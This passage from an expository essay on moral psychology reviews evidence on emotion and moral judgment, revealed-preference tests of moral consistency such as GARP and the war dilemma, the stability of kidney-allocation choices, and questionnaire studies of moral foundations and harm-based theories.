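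If Greene is right, emotion helps to produce one of the most studied judgments in moral psychology, that it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five people. Whether that supports the accident view depends on whether the emotion responds to something morally relevant. Debunkers such as Singer say it responds to physical closeness, which has no moral importance. But it may also respond to the use of a man's body to stop the trolley, which many moral principles forbid.

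### Brain damage

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is necessary for normal emotions, especially social ones such as guilt. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with damage to this region on both sides of the brain. These patients were more willing to approve of harming one person to save several than were healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere in the brain.

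People sweat slightly when they are emotionally aroused, which makes their skin conduct electricity better. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people with stronger skin responses to these dilemmas were less likely to endorse the harm, while the patients endorsed it without first showing such a response. By contrast, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, showed more arousal than healthy people and approved less often of harming one person to save others.

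This evidence fits Greene's model, but a lack of feeling can't explain all the behavior of patients with prefrontal damage. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that these patients refuse unfair offers more often than other people do, which looks like too much emotion. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that they also tend to judge acts by their outcomes and neglect the person's intentions. The damage may therefore make it harder for them to consider anything they aren't directly shown, including another person's thoughts.

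The patients also answer most other moral questions normally, including questions about doing serious harm for no greater good. If every moral judgment came from emotion felt at the time, losing much of that emotion should have affected those answers too.

Patients injured as adults may rely on values they learned when their emotions were intact. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that damage to this part of the brain before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it. People may need emotion more to acquire values than to apply them. But few people suffer such damage so early, and their behaviour doesn't show whether they know that what they do is wrong.

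### Psychopathy and drugs

Psychopaths respond weakly to other people's distress. The psychologist James Blair proposed that most people have a mechanism that makes them feel bad when they see someone suffer, and that this is how they learn that hitting someone is worse than breaking a rule of etiquette. In 1995 he compared ten psychopathic patients in secure hospitals with ten other patients. The psychopaths didn't properly distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, but their mistake was to treat breaches of convention as moral wrongs, perhaps to make a good impression.

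In a 2012 study, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl had 109 prisoners sort acts into moral and conventional wrongs. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did. Someone with little feeling for the victims can apparently still recognize moral wrongs, though they may be repeating what others have taught them.

Researchers can use drugs to temporarily change healthy people's emotions. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin. Compared with a placebo, it made them more likely to judge it wrong to harm one person to save several, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. It also made them less likely to refuse unfair offers in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, so it seems to have made them more reluctant to hurt anyone.

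Propranolol slows the heart and dampens physical arousal. If arousal caused the aversion to pushing someone, the drug should have made people more willing to push. Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues found in 2013 that it made them less willing. The aversion may therefore not depend on a racing heart. Drugs can change moral judgments, but not always in the direction expected from Greene's model.

### Emotions that respond to reasons

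An experienced nurse may feel uneasy about a patient before she can say what is wrong. This emotion isn't arbitrary, because years of seeing patients recover or get worse have trained it. The philosopher Peter Railton argues in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014) that moral feelings can work the same way. Emotions contain expectations about what will go well or badly. When events turn out differently, the expectations change, and over time a feeling comes to summarize far more experience than the person could put into words.

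In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), Joshua May gives feeling alone an even smaller role. He argues that moral judgments mostly depend on quick, often unconscious inferences about things like an act's consequences and the person's intentions. When emotions influence moral judgments, they often do so by affecting these inferences, for instance by drawing attention to a victim. On either account, people who can't explain their verdict on Julie and Mark might still be responding to a reason, such as the risk to the family.

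The weakness of this reply is that experience can also train feelings badly. Nurses find out whether their patients recover. A boy whose family sneers at foreigners also gets regular feedback, but it teaches him what his family approves of, not what foreigners are like. His contempt might be just as quick and confident as the nurse's unease. Railton's argument therefore shows that a value isn't arbitrary just because it comes from emotion, but it doesn't show that most moral feelings were trained well.

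Researchers can test whether a feeling responds to reasons or is arbitrary by changing a relevant fact and leaving everything else the same. Suppose Ana is angry with a man who jumps a queue. If her anger responds to reasons, it should fade when she learns that his child has stopped breathing, stay the same when only the smell of the room changes, and adjust when she repeatedly finds that her expectations were wrong. An arbitrary feeling would depend on the smell or the man's appearance, and new facts wouldn't affect it. Ana would have to agree that the child's condition matters and the smell doesn't, because otherwise the researchers would be testing her feelings against their own values.

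Anger responds fairly well to morally relevant facts. Avramova and Inbar describe research in which people were less angry about an offence when they learned that the offender hadn't acted knowingly. In another experiment they describe, people watched a video of a man beating up a teenager and then judged other, unrelated offenders. Their anger made them more punitive only if they believed that the attacker had escaped punishment. So their anger responded to whether justice had been done, although they still directed it at people who had no part in the attack.

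Disgust is less responsive to intent, since learning that an offender hadn't acted knowingly didn't reduce it. But this difference may come partly from the stories used in the experiments. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) notes that studies disagree about whether intent matters less for offences against purity. It suggests that researchers may have exaggerated the difference by choosing purity offences that are also stranger and more often affect only the offender.

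People who feel disgust don't necessarily judge by it. In an experiment that Landy and Goodwin describe, people read dilemmas in which someone could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. Their beliefs about which choice would do the least harm predicted their verdicts better than how much disgust or sympathy they felt.

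## Tests of whether repeated choices are stable and consistent

Someone who judges a dilemma by the harm on each side still has to decide how much each harm counts. Ana might give a stranger's death the same weight every time, or a different weight in each question. Researchers can test this by asking her many related questions, checking whether her answers fit a single ranking, and repeating some of the questions days later.

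### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Researchers can't observe a person's preferences directly, only what the person picks from the options on offer. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) works from those choices:

1. If Ana chooses A when she could have had B, she finds A at least as good as B.
2. If she could also have had something better than B in one respect and worse in none, she finds A strictly better than B.
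3. These comparisons are transitive, so they form chains.
4. Her choices violate GARP if a chain makes A at least as good as B while another of her choices makes B strictly better than A.

Suppose a country can end a war by bombing enemy cities, which kills civilians, or by fighting on, which kills soldiers. In one case, 6 million soldiers and 2 million civilians are at risk. Ana chooses to spare 1 million civilians and save 3 million soldiers. She could have spared no civilians and saved all 6 million soldiers.

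In another case, 5 million soldiers and 4 million civilians are at risk. Ana could again spare 1 million civilians and save 3 million soldiers, but this time she spares no civilians and saves all 5 million soldiers. In the first case she preferred that compromise to saving 6 million soldiers, which is better than saving 5 million. Her choices are therefore inconsistent, because the first implies that the compromise is strictly better than saving 5 million soldiers, and the second implies that saving 5 million soldiers is at least as good as the compromise.

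In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved what is now called Afriat's theorem: a finite series of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a utility function that always rises with more of any good and under which each purchase was the best the person could afford.

One direction is easy to see. If every choice maximizes a utility function, each step along a chain leads to a bundle with the same utility or less, so the last bundle can't be strictly better than the first. For the other direction, Afriat showed that whenever GARP holds, there are numbers Uᵢ and λᵢ > 0 such that, for every pair of purchases,

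Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ)

Uᵢ is the utility of the bundle xᵢ bought at prices pᵢ on occasion i, and λᵢ is the rate at which extra money adds utility on that occasion. For any bundle x, let u(x) be the smallest value of Uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(x − xᵢ) over all the occasions. Then u(xᵢ) = Uᵢ for each purchased bundle, and no other bundle affordable on that occasion has a higher value.

A researcher can therefore test whether someone's choices could come from a ranking, without guessing what that ranking is. In the war example, lives take the place of goods, and the number of soldiers who die for each civilian spared takes the place of a price.

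### The war dilemma

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) gave 21 versions of this dilemma to 1,745 American adults. Across the versions, 2 to 7 million soldiers and 1 to 6 million civilians were at risk, and each civilian death saved 1.17 to 7 soldiers. People chose the combination of deaths that felt morally right to them. Six versions offered only the two extremes, sparing all the civilians or saving all the soldiers, and the other 15 also offered compromises.

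Everyone answered the 21 versions twice, once under each of two descriptions of the war. In the basic description, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war (845 participants) or the soldiers had volunteered (900 participants).

Compromises were common, with 71 percent of people choosing at least one. Depending on the description, 71 to 78 percent never violated GARP, although it was possible to violate it up to 152 times. The researchers compared people's answers with those of simulated agents. Some agents chose at random. Others took each answer from a randomly chosen participant, so they responded to incentives as participants did on average but mixed different people's answers. A third kind copied a perfectly consistent participant but changed one answer at random. The results for the basic description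 were:

| Who answered | Never violated GARP | Median violations |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 0 |
| Consistent agents with one random slip | 39% | 1 |
| Agents that only follow incentives | About 0% | 45 |
| Agents that choose at random | About 0% | 61 |

The most informative comparison is with the agents that followed incentives. Real people had given each of their answers, so their 45 violations came from combining different people's views. A real person's answers are far more consistent with each other. The results for people who compromised matter more than the overall figure, because anyone who always chooses the same extreme passes automatically.

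It is less clear how these people made their choices. Guzmán and colleagues rule out deliberate reasoning because a person would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons. They also conclude that no inflexible rule could produce compromises that satisfy GARP, but someone who always spares half the civilians, rounding down when the number is odd, never violates it in the 21 versions. Wherever a compromise is on offer, this rule happens to pick an option with the highest product of civilians spared and soldiers saved. Not everyone can have used it, because on average people saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. Still, a person can pass the test by following a rule of thumb, without weighing values.

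The test also depends on how researchers describe the options. Participants saw numbers of deaths, which Guzmán and colleagues converted into numbers of lives saved. Ana's compromise saves 1 million civilians and 3 million soldiers in both cases, but 1 million civilians die in the first case and 3 million in the second. If we describe her options by deaths, her two choices no longer contradict each other. As with the traveller who might stay at home or go mountaineering, someone has to decide what counts as the same option. The low number of violations suggests that counting lives saved was reasonable here. The researchers also had to assume that people prefer to save more lives, because someone who was indifferent between all outcomes could choose anything without contradiction.

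### The weight of a civilian's life

Guzmán and colleagues fitted a utility function, which they call a rightness function, to the average answer in each version. If c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved, in millions, the rightness of an outcome is

v(c, s) = α^(1/σ) c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) s^((σ−1)/σ)

The weight α is between 0 and 1 and measures how much civilians count compared with soldiers. The number σ measures how strongly choices respond when the price of saving a soldier changes. It came out close to 2 under every description, and with σ = 2 the formula becomes

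v(c, s) = √(αc) + √((1−α)s)

Because of the square roots, each additional million lives in a group adds less than the million before, which makes compromises attractive. The fitted weight on civilians was 0.61 when neither group was willing to fight, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war.

Take the version with 6 million soldiers and 3 million civilians at risk, in which each civilian death saves two soldiers:

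| Civilians spared (millions) | Soldiers saved (millions) | Rightness if α = 0.61 | Rightness if α = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.35 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.99 | **1.90** |
| 1 | 4 | **2.03** | 1.79 |
| 0 | 6 | 1.53 | 1.10 |

With conscripted soldiers, the best option is to spare 1 million civilians, with a score of √0.61 + √(0.39 × 4) = 0.78 + 1.25 = 2.03. When the soldiers are volunteers, their lives count for less and the best option is to spare 2 million civilians.

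These weights describe an average and may not describe any actual person. If half the participants had spared every civilian and the other half none, the average would still have looked like a compromise. But individuals also changed their answers in a sensible direction. Guzmán and colleagues checked whether anyone let more people in a group die when that group was unwilling than when it was willing. Of the 1,378 people who didn't give the same extreme answer throughout, 62 percent didn't do this in any of the 21 versions.

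This supports the structure view more directly than the GARP results do. Across 21 different sets of numbers, people seem to have applied the general idea that those who choose to take part in a war should bear more of its risks. Guzmán and colleagues didn't ask whether anyone could state this idea, so people might follow it without being able to put it into words.

### Greene's objection

Guzmán and colleagues presented their results as refuting Joshua Greene's dual-process model, in which an emotional aversion to doing harm competes with a calculation of the consequences. In 2012 Greene and Fiery Cushman suggested that the aversion works as an absolute demand, which a person can't trade against other values. They called this speculative and asked for a test. If they were right, nobody should feel that killing some of the civilians is the right answer, because every compromise violates the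 demand.

Greene replied that his theory doesn't deny that people can compromise, and cited a later paper of his on how people combine emotion and calculation into one judgment. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer that this misses their main point, which is that the compromises satisfy GARP. They add that the paper Greene cites tested only extreme judgments and describes no process that would keep compromises consistent from one version to the next.

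The results count heavily against an absolute demand. People who compromised chose a compromise in 58 percent of the cases that allowed one, which is too often to be accidental. But Greene's model is easy to repair. Suppose a person's aversion to killing civilians sets the weight on civilians, calculation sets the weight on soldiers, and the person picks the option with the highest total. This person would be maximizing a rightness function and would satisfy GARP. We therefore can't use the experiment to determine whether the weights come from emotion, or to choose between Hume's view that values are orderly feelings and a view that gives reason a larger part.

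### How often people change their answers

The war experiment took about 15 minutes, so it tested consistency but not stability. GARP isn't a good test of stability anyway. If Ana answers the same question differently a week later, she may be indifferent between the two answers, which GARP allows.

People also do worse on the test when they face more choices and finer ones. In Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues' *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* (2019), 33 people in a brain scanner made 108 choices between lotteries, each time picking a point on a line that traded one possible prize against another. Every one of them violated GARP, with a median of 59 violations, far fewer than the median of about 4,570 for simulated random choosers. Most of their violations were also small. For the typical person, the budgets would have to shrink by only about 4 percent for the contradictions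 to disappear, compared with 52 percent for random choosers. The researchers suggest that the brain's estimate of an option's value varies a little each time, as its estimates of brightness or loudness do.

If that is right, people should change their minds mostly about close calls. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize them. The analysis covered responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

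Some of the pairs were easy. Almost everyone in the second study preferred a patient who had waited seven years for a kidney to one who had waited one year, would be able to work less and was morbidly obese. On such pairs, people chose their usual patient at least 99 percent of the time. Other pairs were hard:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
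| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly hours of work afterwards | 10 | 30 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

Overall, 63 percent of the answers favoured patient A. The average person chose their usual patient 86 percent of the time, and the other two hard pairs gave similar results. People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness isn't a good explanation for the switches. The closer the two patients were by a person's own apparent priorities, the more often that person switched.

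Choices that are 86 percent consistent are less stable than they sound, because someone who picks patient A on 86 occasions out of 100 will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions 24 percent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). If the students' choices in Lemli and Landy's study of cancer programmes were about as unstable, perhaps half of their preference reversals would have happened even if the method of asking had stayed the same. This is only a rough guide, because that study was about cancer treatments rather than kidneys. Boerstler and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8 to 20 percent of people changed their verdict on whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

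Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney study with more people. They recruited 1,410 and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. The patients in each pair differed in up to eight ways, including past violent crimes and how much they drank. Participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when there were more considerations on each side. The true rates may be higher, since people who come back for at least three sessions and pass every attention check are probably more careful than most.

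### Shifting priorities

Changes in single answers don't show whether a person's priorities have changed. Both kidney studies therefore trained a statistical model on each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for other pairs of patients. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for 80 percent of pairs, compared with 73 percent for models of different people. This suggests that one person's priorities in different sessions were only slightly more alike than the priorities of different people.

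The comparison exaggerates the problem, though. Each single-session model used about 60 answers, while the models for comparing different people used all of a person's sessions and so had less random error. The researchers also simulated someone who always followed the same list of rules. Even then, models from different sessions agreed on only 89 percent of pairs. Agreement for real people was about nine percentage points lower, and that gap is a better measure of how much their priorities changed.

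Keswani and colleagues found that models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). They also split people at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their models. The 147 people who were more stable on both relied more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them, perhaps because they were getting tired or working out what they thought. The 153 who were less stable on both kept changing how much importance they gave to different features.

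These differences matter when training AI systems on such answers. Models that were each trained on one person's choices made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable. For the least stable group, predictions also tended to get worse over time. More data from the same session wouldn't solve this, because the person's later answers no longer follow the earlier pattern.

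### Answers without opinions

Unstable answers could mean that a person has no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that this is true of many people who answer surveys. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. People's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as they predicted those in 1958. If people had been changing their minds gradually, their answers should have changed more over four years than over two. Converse concluded that a small group had firm opinions, while nearly everyone else answered as if at random.

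Converse considered this question an extreme case, and other questions fitted the pattern less well. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that the questions were vague, so someone with a steady opinion might answer them differently on different days. For example, a person who wants public power stations but private housing has a clear view but no good way to express it in their answer.

We can apply Converse's reasoning to the kidney studies. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, each hard pair appeared up to 20 times. Someone who decided by coin toss all 20 times would nearly always choose their more frequent pick less than 70 percent of the time. Only eight or nine participants were that unstable on any one pair, and between 15 and 23 chose the same patient every time. So most people did have an opinion, even about the hard pairs, but many did not hold it firmly. The gradual drift that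 Keswani and colleagues found also suggests that some people's priorities really changed, because people choosing at random would contradict their earlier choices as often after a day as after two weeks.

People may find it easier to judge questions about kidney patients than about power stations, since everyone understands what is at stake for a patient. They may have far fewer real opinions about policies they rarely think about.

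### Orderly choices from an arbitrary start

People can also choose consistently without having had settled values beforehand. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so their ranking of the two products was consistent even though an arbitrary number influenced how much they would pay.

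The same thing happened with an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. After 132 people heard 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream, researchers asked some of them whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear it for various lengths of time. The first group demanded 40 cents on average and the second 60 cents. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, in similar proportions, and the gap between them didn't close over nine rounds.

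A further experiment, with noises ten times as long, suggests that the order comes from people adjusting later prices to fit their first one. People whose first offer was for 100 seconds of noise asked for $3.78, and people whose first offer was for 600 seconds asked for only $5.16, so at first they barely took the length into account. Both groups then priced the other lengths, and adjusted sensibly for longer and shorter noises. By the end, those who had started with the short noise wanted $7.15 for 600 seconds, while those who had started with the long one wanted $2.01 for 100 seconds.

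Ariely and colleagues conclude that people may satisfy the economists' axioms because they remember their earlier choices and stay consistent with them. In a later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, they report that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a much smaller effect of arbitrary numbers. But whatever the size of the effect, choices that start from an arbitrary number can still pass GARP.

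Something similar could have happened in the war dilemma. A participant might have spared half the civilians in the first version because the middle option looked reasonable, then kept sparing half. That person would never have violated GARP, and would have needed to remember only one number rather than 435 comparisons. Guzmán and colleagues could test this by mentioning an irrelevant percentage before the first question. If people's weights moved towards it while their answers still satisfied GARP, their consistency would be the kind Ariely and colleagues describe.

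### Rankings built for the occasion

Guzmán and colleagues think that people construct a ranking for each situation and forget it afterwards. Their evidence is that 78 percent of people gave different answers under the two descriptions of the war. About half of these people never violated GARP under either description, so they had apparently followed one consistent ranking under the first and a different one under the second.

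This idea can reconcile the war dilemma with the kidney studies. Suppose Ana gives civilians a weight of 0.61 on Monday and uses it for all 21 versions, so her answers fit together. By Thursday she has forgotten it, thinks about the war again and arrives at 0.70. Her new answers also fit together, but a few differ from Monday's, and as in the kidney studies, these are the ones where two options were nearly equal. Preferences that people construct when asked can therefore be consistent within a sitting but change between sittings.

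The difference may arise because the kidney patients differed in up to eight ways, while the war dilemma involves only two numbers, so the patients may have been harder to judge the same way twice. Random variation of the kind Kurtz-David and colleagues describe would also affect hard choices most, even if a person's ranking never changed. Researchers could test whether people construct a new ranking each time by giving the war dilemma to the same people a week later. If they do, most of a person's answers should shift in the same direction, towards civilians or towards soldiers, whereas random variation should produce changes in both directions.

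### Order across topics

Even perfectly consistent choices in the war dilemma would cover only one question, how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. The structure view is much broader, because it implies that what Ana thinks about war should help us predict what she thinks about kidneys, promises or queues.

None of these experiments tested the same people on two unrelated moral topics. The closest evidence is the change in people's answers when civilians or soldiers became willing participants, which suggests that people applied one idea about consent to two descriptions of a war. Ariely and colleagues found that the first price people considered for listening to one kind of sound still influenced the payment they asked for to hear two other kinds. But the arbitrary price had no detectable effect on how annoying they found the noise compared with missing a bus or spilling an ice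 cream, so the pattern in their prices didn't extend to a different way of judging the same experience.

Converse measured how well a person's opinion on one political issue predicted their opinion on another. The connections were much stronger among candidates for Congress than among the general public. Candidates defend their positions as a set throughout their careers, and their parties tell them which positions belong together, so they may have learned these connections.

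The theory of Guzmán and colleagues gives no reason to expect people's choices to be very consistent across topics. They believe that evolution produced separate sets of rules for relatives, friends, trading partners and allies, and that people weigh these rules against each other again in each dilemma. On this account, everyone has a general ability to make consistent trade-offs, but the weights they use in one situation may have little to do with those they use in the next. A person's choices could therefore be highly consistent within every topic while showing almost no consistency across topics.

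Researchers could test this with existing tasks. Some people shift more of the deaths onto civilians who supported the war. If this is because they think people should bear the consequences of their own choices, they should also be more reluctant than others to give a kidney to a patient who drank heavily. A model that estimates from the war dilemma how much responsibility matters to Ana could then predict some of her choices between patients before she makes any. If it did no better than a model trained on strangers' answers, her consistency about the war would be little evidence about the rest of her values.

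## Questionnaire studies of how values are organized

Questionnaires cover more ground than experiments on a single dilemma, because researchers can ask thousands of people how much they care about many different things and see which answers go together. Psychologists have used them to support three accounts of how values are related:

- In moral foundations theory, people have several separate moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, and can't reduce one to another.
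- In the harm-based theory, people condemn an act because they think it harms somebody, so all moral concerns have the same root.
- In Shalom Schwartz's theory, everyone has the same basic values, which form a circle. Neighbouring values support each other and opposite ones conflict.

### What a correlation across people can show

Much of the evidence for all three accounts consists of correlations across people. Suppose eight people rate the importance of tradition and of obedience from 1 to 5. Four of them grew up in strict households and four in relaxed ones:

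| Household | Value | First person | Second person | Third person | Fourth person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Tradition | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Strict | Obedience | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Relaxed | Tradition | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Relaxed | Obedience | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The correlation between ratings of tradition and obedience is 0.90 across all eight people, but zero among the four from strict households and among the other four. Once we know how someone grew up, their rating of tradition doesn't help us predict their rating of obedience. Strict parents taught their children both values, which produced the overall correlation without any child having to work out one value from the other.

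People can also derive one value from another without their answers being correlated. If everyone thinks it is wrong to poison a cousin because it is wrong to kill, everyone will give both statements the highest rating. A correlation measures whether people who differ on one question also differ on another, so researchers can't use it to detect this link when everyone gives the same ratings.

### Moral foundations

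Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues originally proposed five foundations of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, the theory includes the claims that morality has an innate "first draft", which culture edits, and that it has several foundations because our ancestors faced several problems in living together.

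The first questionnaire had 30 questions in two formats. For half of them, people rated how relevant a consideration was when they decided whether something was wrong, and for the rest they agreed or disagreed with moral statements. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analysed answers from 464,229 people and found that a statistical model fitted much better once it allowed for the two formats. Part of the pattern in the answers therefore came from the question format.

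*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, presents a revised questionnaire that uses only statements. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. The revision also splits fairness into equality, which means giving everyone the same, and proportionality, which means giving people what they have earned. Each of the six foundations has six statements, and people rate how well each statement describes them from 1 to 5. The main study had 3,902 participants in 19 countries.

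Researchers turn such answers into a structure by factor analysis. They assume that each answer depends on a few hidden factors:

x = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + λ₆f₆ + e

Here x is a person's answer to one statement, the f's are the person's scores on the six factors, and e is everything else that affects the answer. The λ's are called loadings. If a statement has a loading of 0.8 on a factor, someone who scores one standard deviation higher on that factor answers 0.8 standard deviations higher on average. A computer looks for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between the answers. For example, two statements in favour of equal incomes had loadings of 0.88 and 0.86 on equality and almost none on anything else, so their predicted correlation is about 0.88 × 0.86 = 0.76.

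The six-factor model fitted well, scoring 0.979 on a common index of fit where 1 is perfect. A stricter version, in which each statement could depend only on its own foundation, scored 0.896, just under the usual minimum of 0.90.

This good fit is weaker evidence for six separate concerns than it seems. Atari and colleagues wrote 116 statements with the six foundations in mind and discarded 80 of them in stages, often because a statement had a weak loading or depended on more than one foundation. This is a sensible way to build a questionnaire, but if many ordinary moral opinions involve two concerns at once, it would have removed the statements that showed this.

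Some of the strongest loadings also come from statements that are nearly the same. One is that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money, and another is that society would have fewer problems if people had the same income. Someone who agrees with both has responded consistently to two wordings of nearly the same idea, but has hardly derived one opinion from another.

The purity statements held together least well. The statements about chastity and virginity had loadings of 0.84 and 0.79 on the purity factor. A statement about treating the body as a temple had a loading of only 0.21 on purity, lower than its loading of 0.37 on authority. Statements about natural medicines and foul language also had purity loadings below 0.30. The purity factor therefore seems to be mainly about sexual restraint.

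Equality and proportionality were separate in the sense that a person's score on one only weakly predicted their score on the other, with an average correlation of 0.21 across the 19 countries. A positive correlation is odd, because if everyone earned the same, hard workers couldn't earn more. Perhaps people treat both as considerations that count in favour of an arrangement, like Ross's prima facie duties. Or perhaps some people choose high numbers regardless of the statement. All 36 statements express support for a moral concern, so this habit would raise the correlations between all of them.

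Atari and colleagues also grouped the foundations by how strongly they are connected, and in 16 of the 19 countries all six ended up in one group. That could mean that the foundations have a common origin, which would fit the harm-based theory, or it could reflect only the same tendency of some people to give higher ratings than others.

### Perceived harm as the common root

Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and their colleagues call their theory dyadic morality because they think people understand wrongdoing as involving a pair, one who harms and one who is harmed. What counts as harm depends on a person's culture. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022) discusses the anthropologist Richard Shweder's interviews with Brahmins in India, who condemned a son for eating chicken shortly after his father's death. Moral foundations theorists would call this a concern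 for purity, but the Brahmins also believed that eating the chicken would keep the father's soul from reaching the afterlife. Given that belief, they could derive their verdict from the same principle that leads an American to condemn assault.

If the theory is right, people should see harm in acts that researchers consider harmless, and those who see more harm should condemn the acts more. Stanley and colleagues found both in their studies of the cousins and the laboratory assistant, but people may see harm because they already disapprove. Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward tried to rule this out in 2014 with experiments in which supposedly harmless wrongs automatically brought victims and suffering to mind. Their results make it unlikely that people always invent the harm afterwards through deliberate reasoning, but a quick feeling of disapproval could still come first and make the act seem harmful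 a moment later.

Gray and colleagues also criticize the idea of purity. They reviewed psychological research from 1990 to 2019 and found about nine meanings of the word, from respecting God to not eating gross things. Researchers had counted sibling incest, selling one's soul, keeping an untidy home and wearing clothes that don't match as offences against purity. According to Gray and colleagues, these acts have little in common except that they don't obviously harm another person. They accept that people often appeal to purity in moral arguments, but they found no good evidence that a separate psychological mechanism produces judgments about purity. The weak loadings in the 2023 questionnaire are consistent with this criticism.

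The concept of harm is open to a similar criticism. A broken arm, a humiliating remark and a soul shut out of the afterlife also have little in common, and a definition broad enough to cover all three lets a researcher find harm in almost anything a person condemns. The theory would be easier to test if researchers found out what a person believes about an act's consequences before mentioning that anyone objects to it, then used those beliefs to predict the person's verdict.

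### Whether intent matters less for purity

If purity has its own mechanism, judgments about it might follow different rules. In 2011 Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe found that people readily excused someone who accidentally poisoned another person, but were less forgiving of someone who accidentally committed incest.

In *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains*, Sweetman and Newman (2020) repeated one of these experiments with 400 people and analysed answers from 383. Each person read one of four stories in which Sam either poisons a cousin or has sex with a long-lost sibling, knowingly or unknowingly. Sam's ignorance again excused the poisoning more than the incest. This difference accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in ratings that remained after accounting for the separate effects of intent and type of offence. The figure was 7 percent in the original experiment,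 which had 80 people.

The experiment had only one story of each kind, though, and incest is also stranger than poisoning. Tom Kupfer and colleagues therefore wrote 14 pairs of everyday acts, matched as closely as possible within each pair. In one pair, someone leaving a crowded lift either presses the buttons for all the floors or farts. Intent seemed to matter slightly less for the impure acts, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and Kupfer's team concluded that intent matters equally for both kinds.

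In *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent* (2026), Sweetman and McManus calculated that with only 14 pairs, the experiment would have had at most a 25 percent chance of detecting a small effect (d = 0.2), however many people took part. They added 56 similar pairs and analysed ratings from 226 Americans on a scale from 0 to 6. Participants rated deliberate acts as more wrong than accidental ones, by an average of about 2.4 points for harmful acts and 1.9 points for impure ones. This half-point difference (d = 0.27) was statistically significant. Kupfer and colleagues had found a difference of almost the same size, which became significant when Sweetman and McManus reanalysed the data with a method better suited to rating scales.

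Intent matters less for impure acts than for harmful ones, but only slightly when the acts are comparable. Sweetman and McManus point out that this result doesn't favour separate mechanisms over a single one that gives intent somewhat less weight in some cases. The result also gives the structure view some support, because the effect of intent on impure acts was about four-fifths as large as its effect on harmful ones. People apparently apply the same idea, that accidents are less wrong, both to harmful acts such as jumping a queue and to impure ones such as farting in a lift.

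Participants rated the impure acts as no less harmful than the others, as the harm-based theory predicts. But all these acts bother somebody, so the ratings can't show how people judge an act that affects nobody else.

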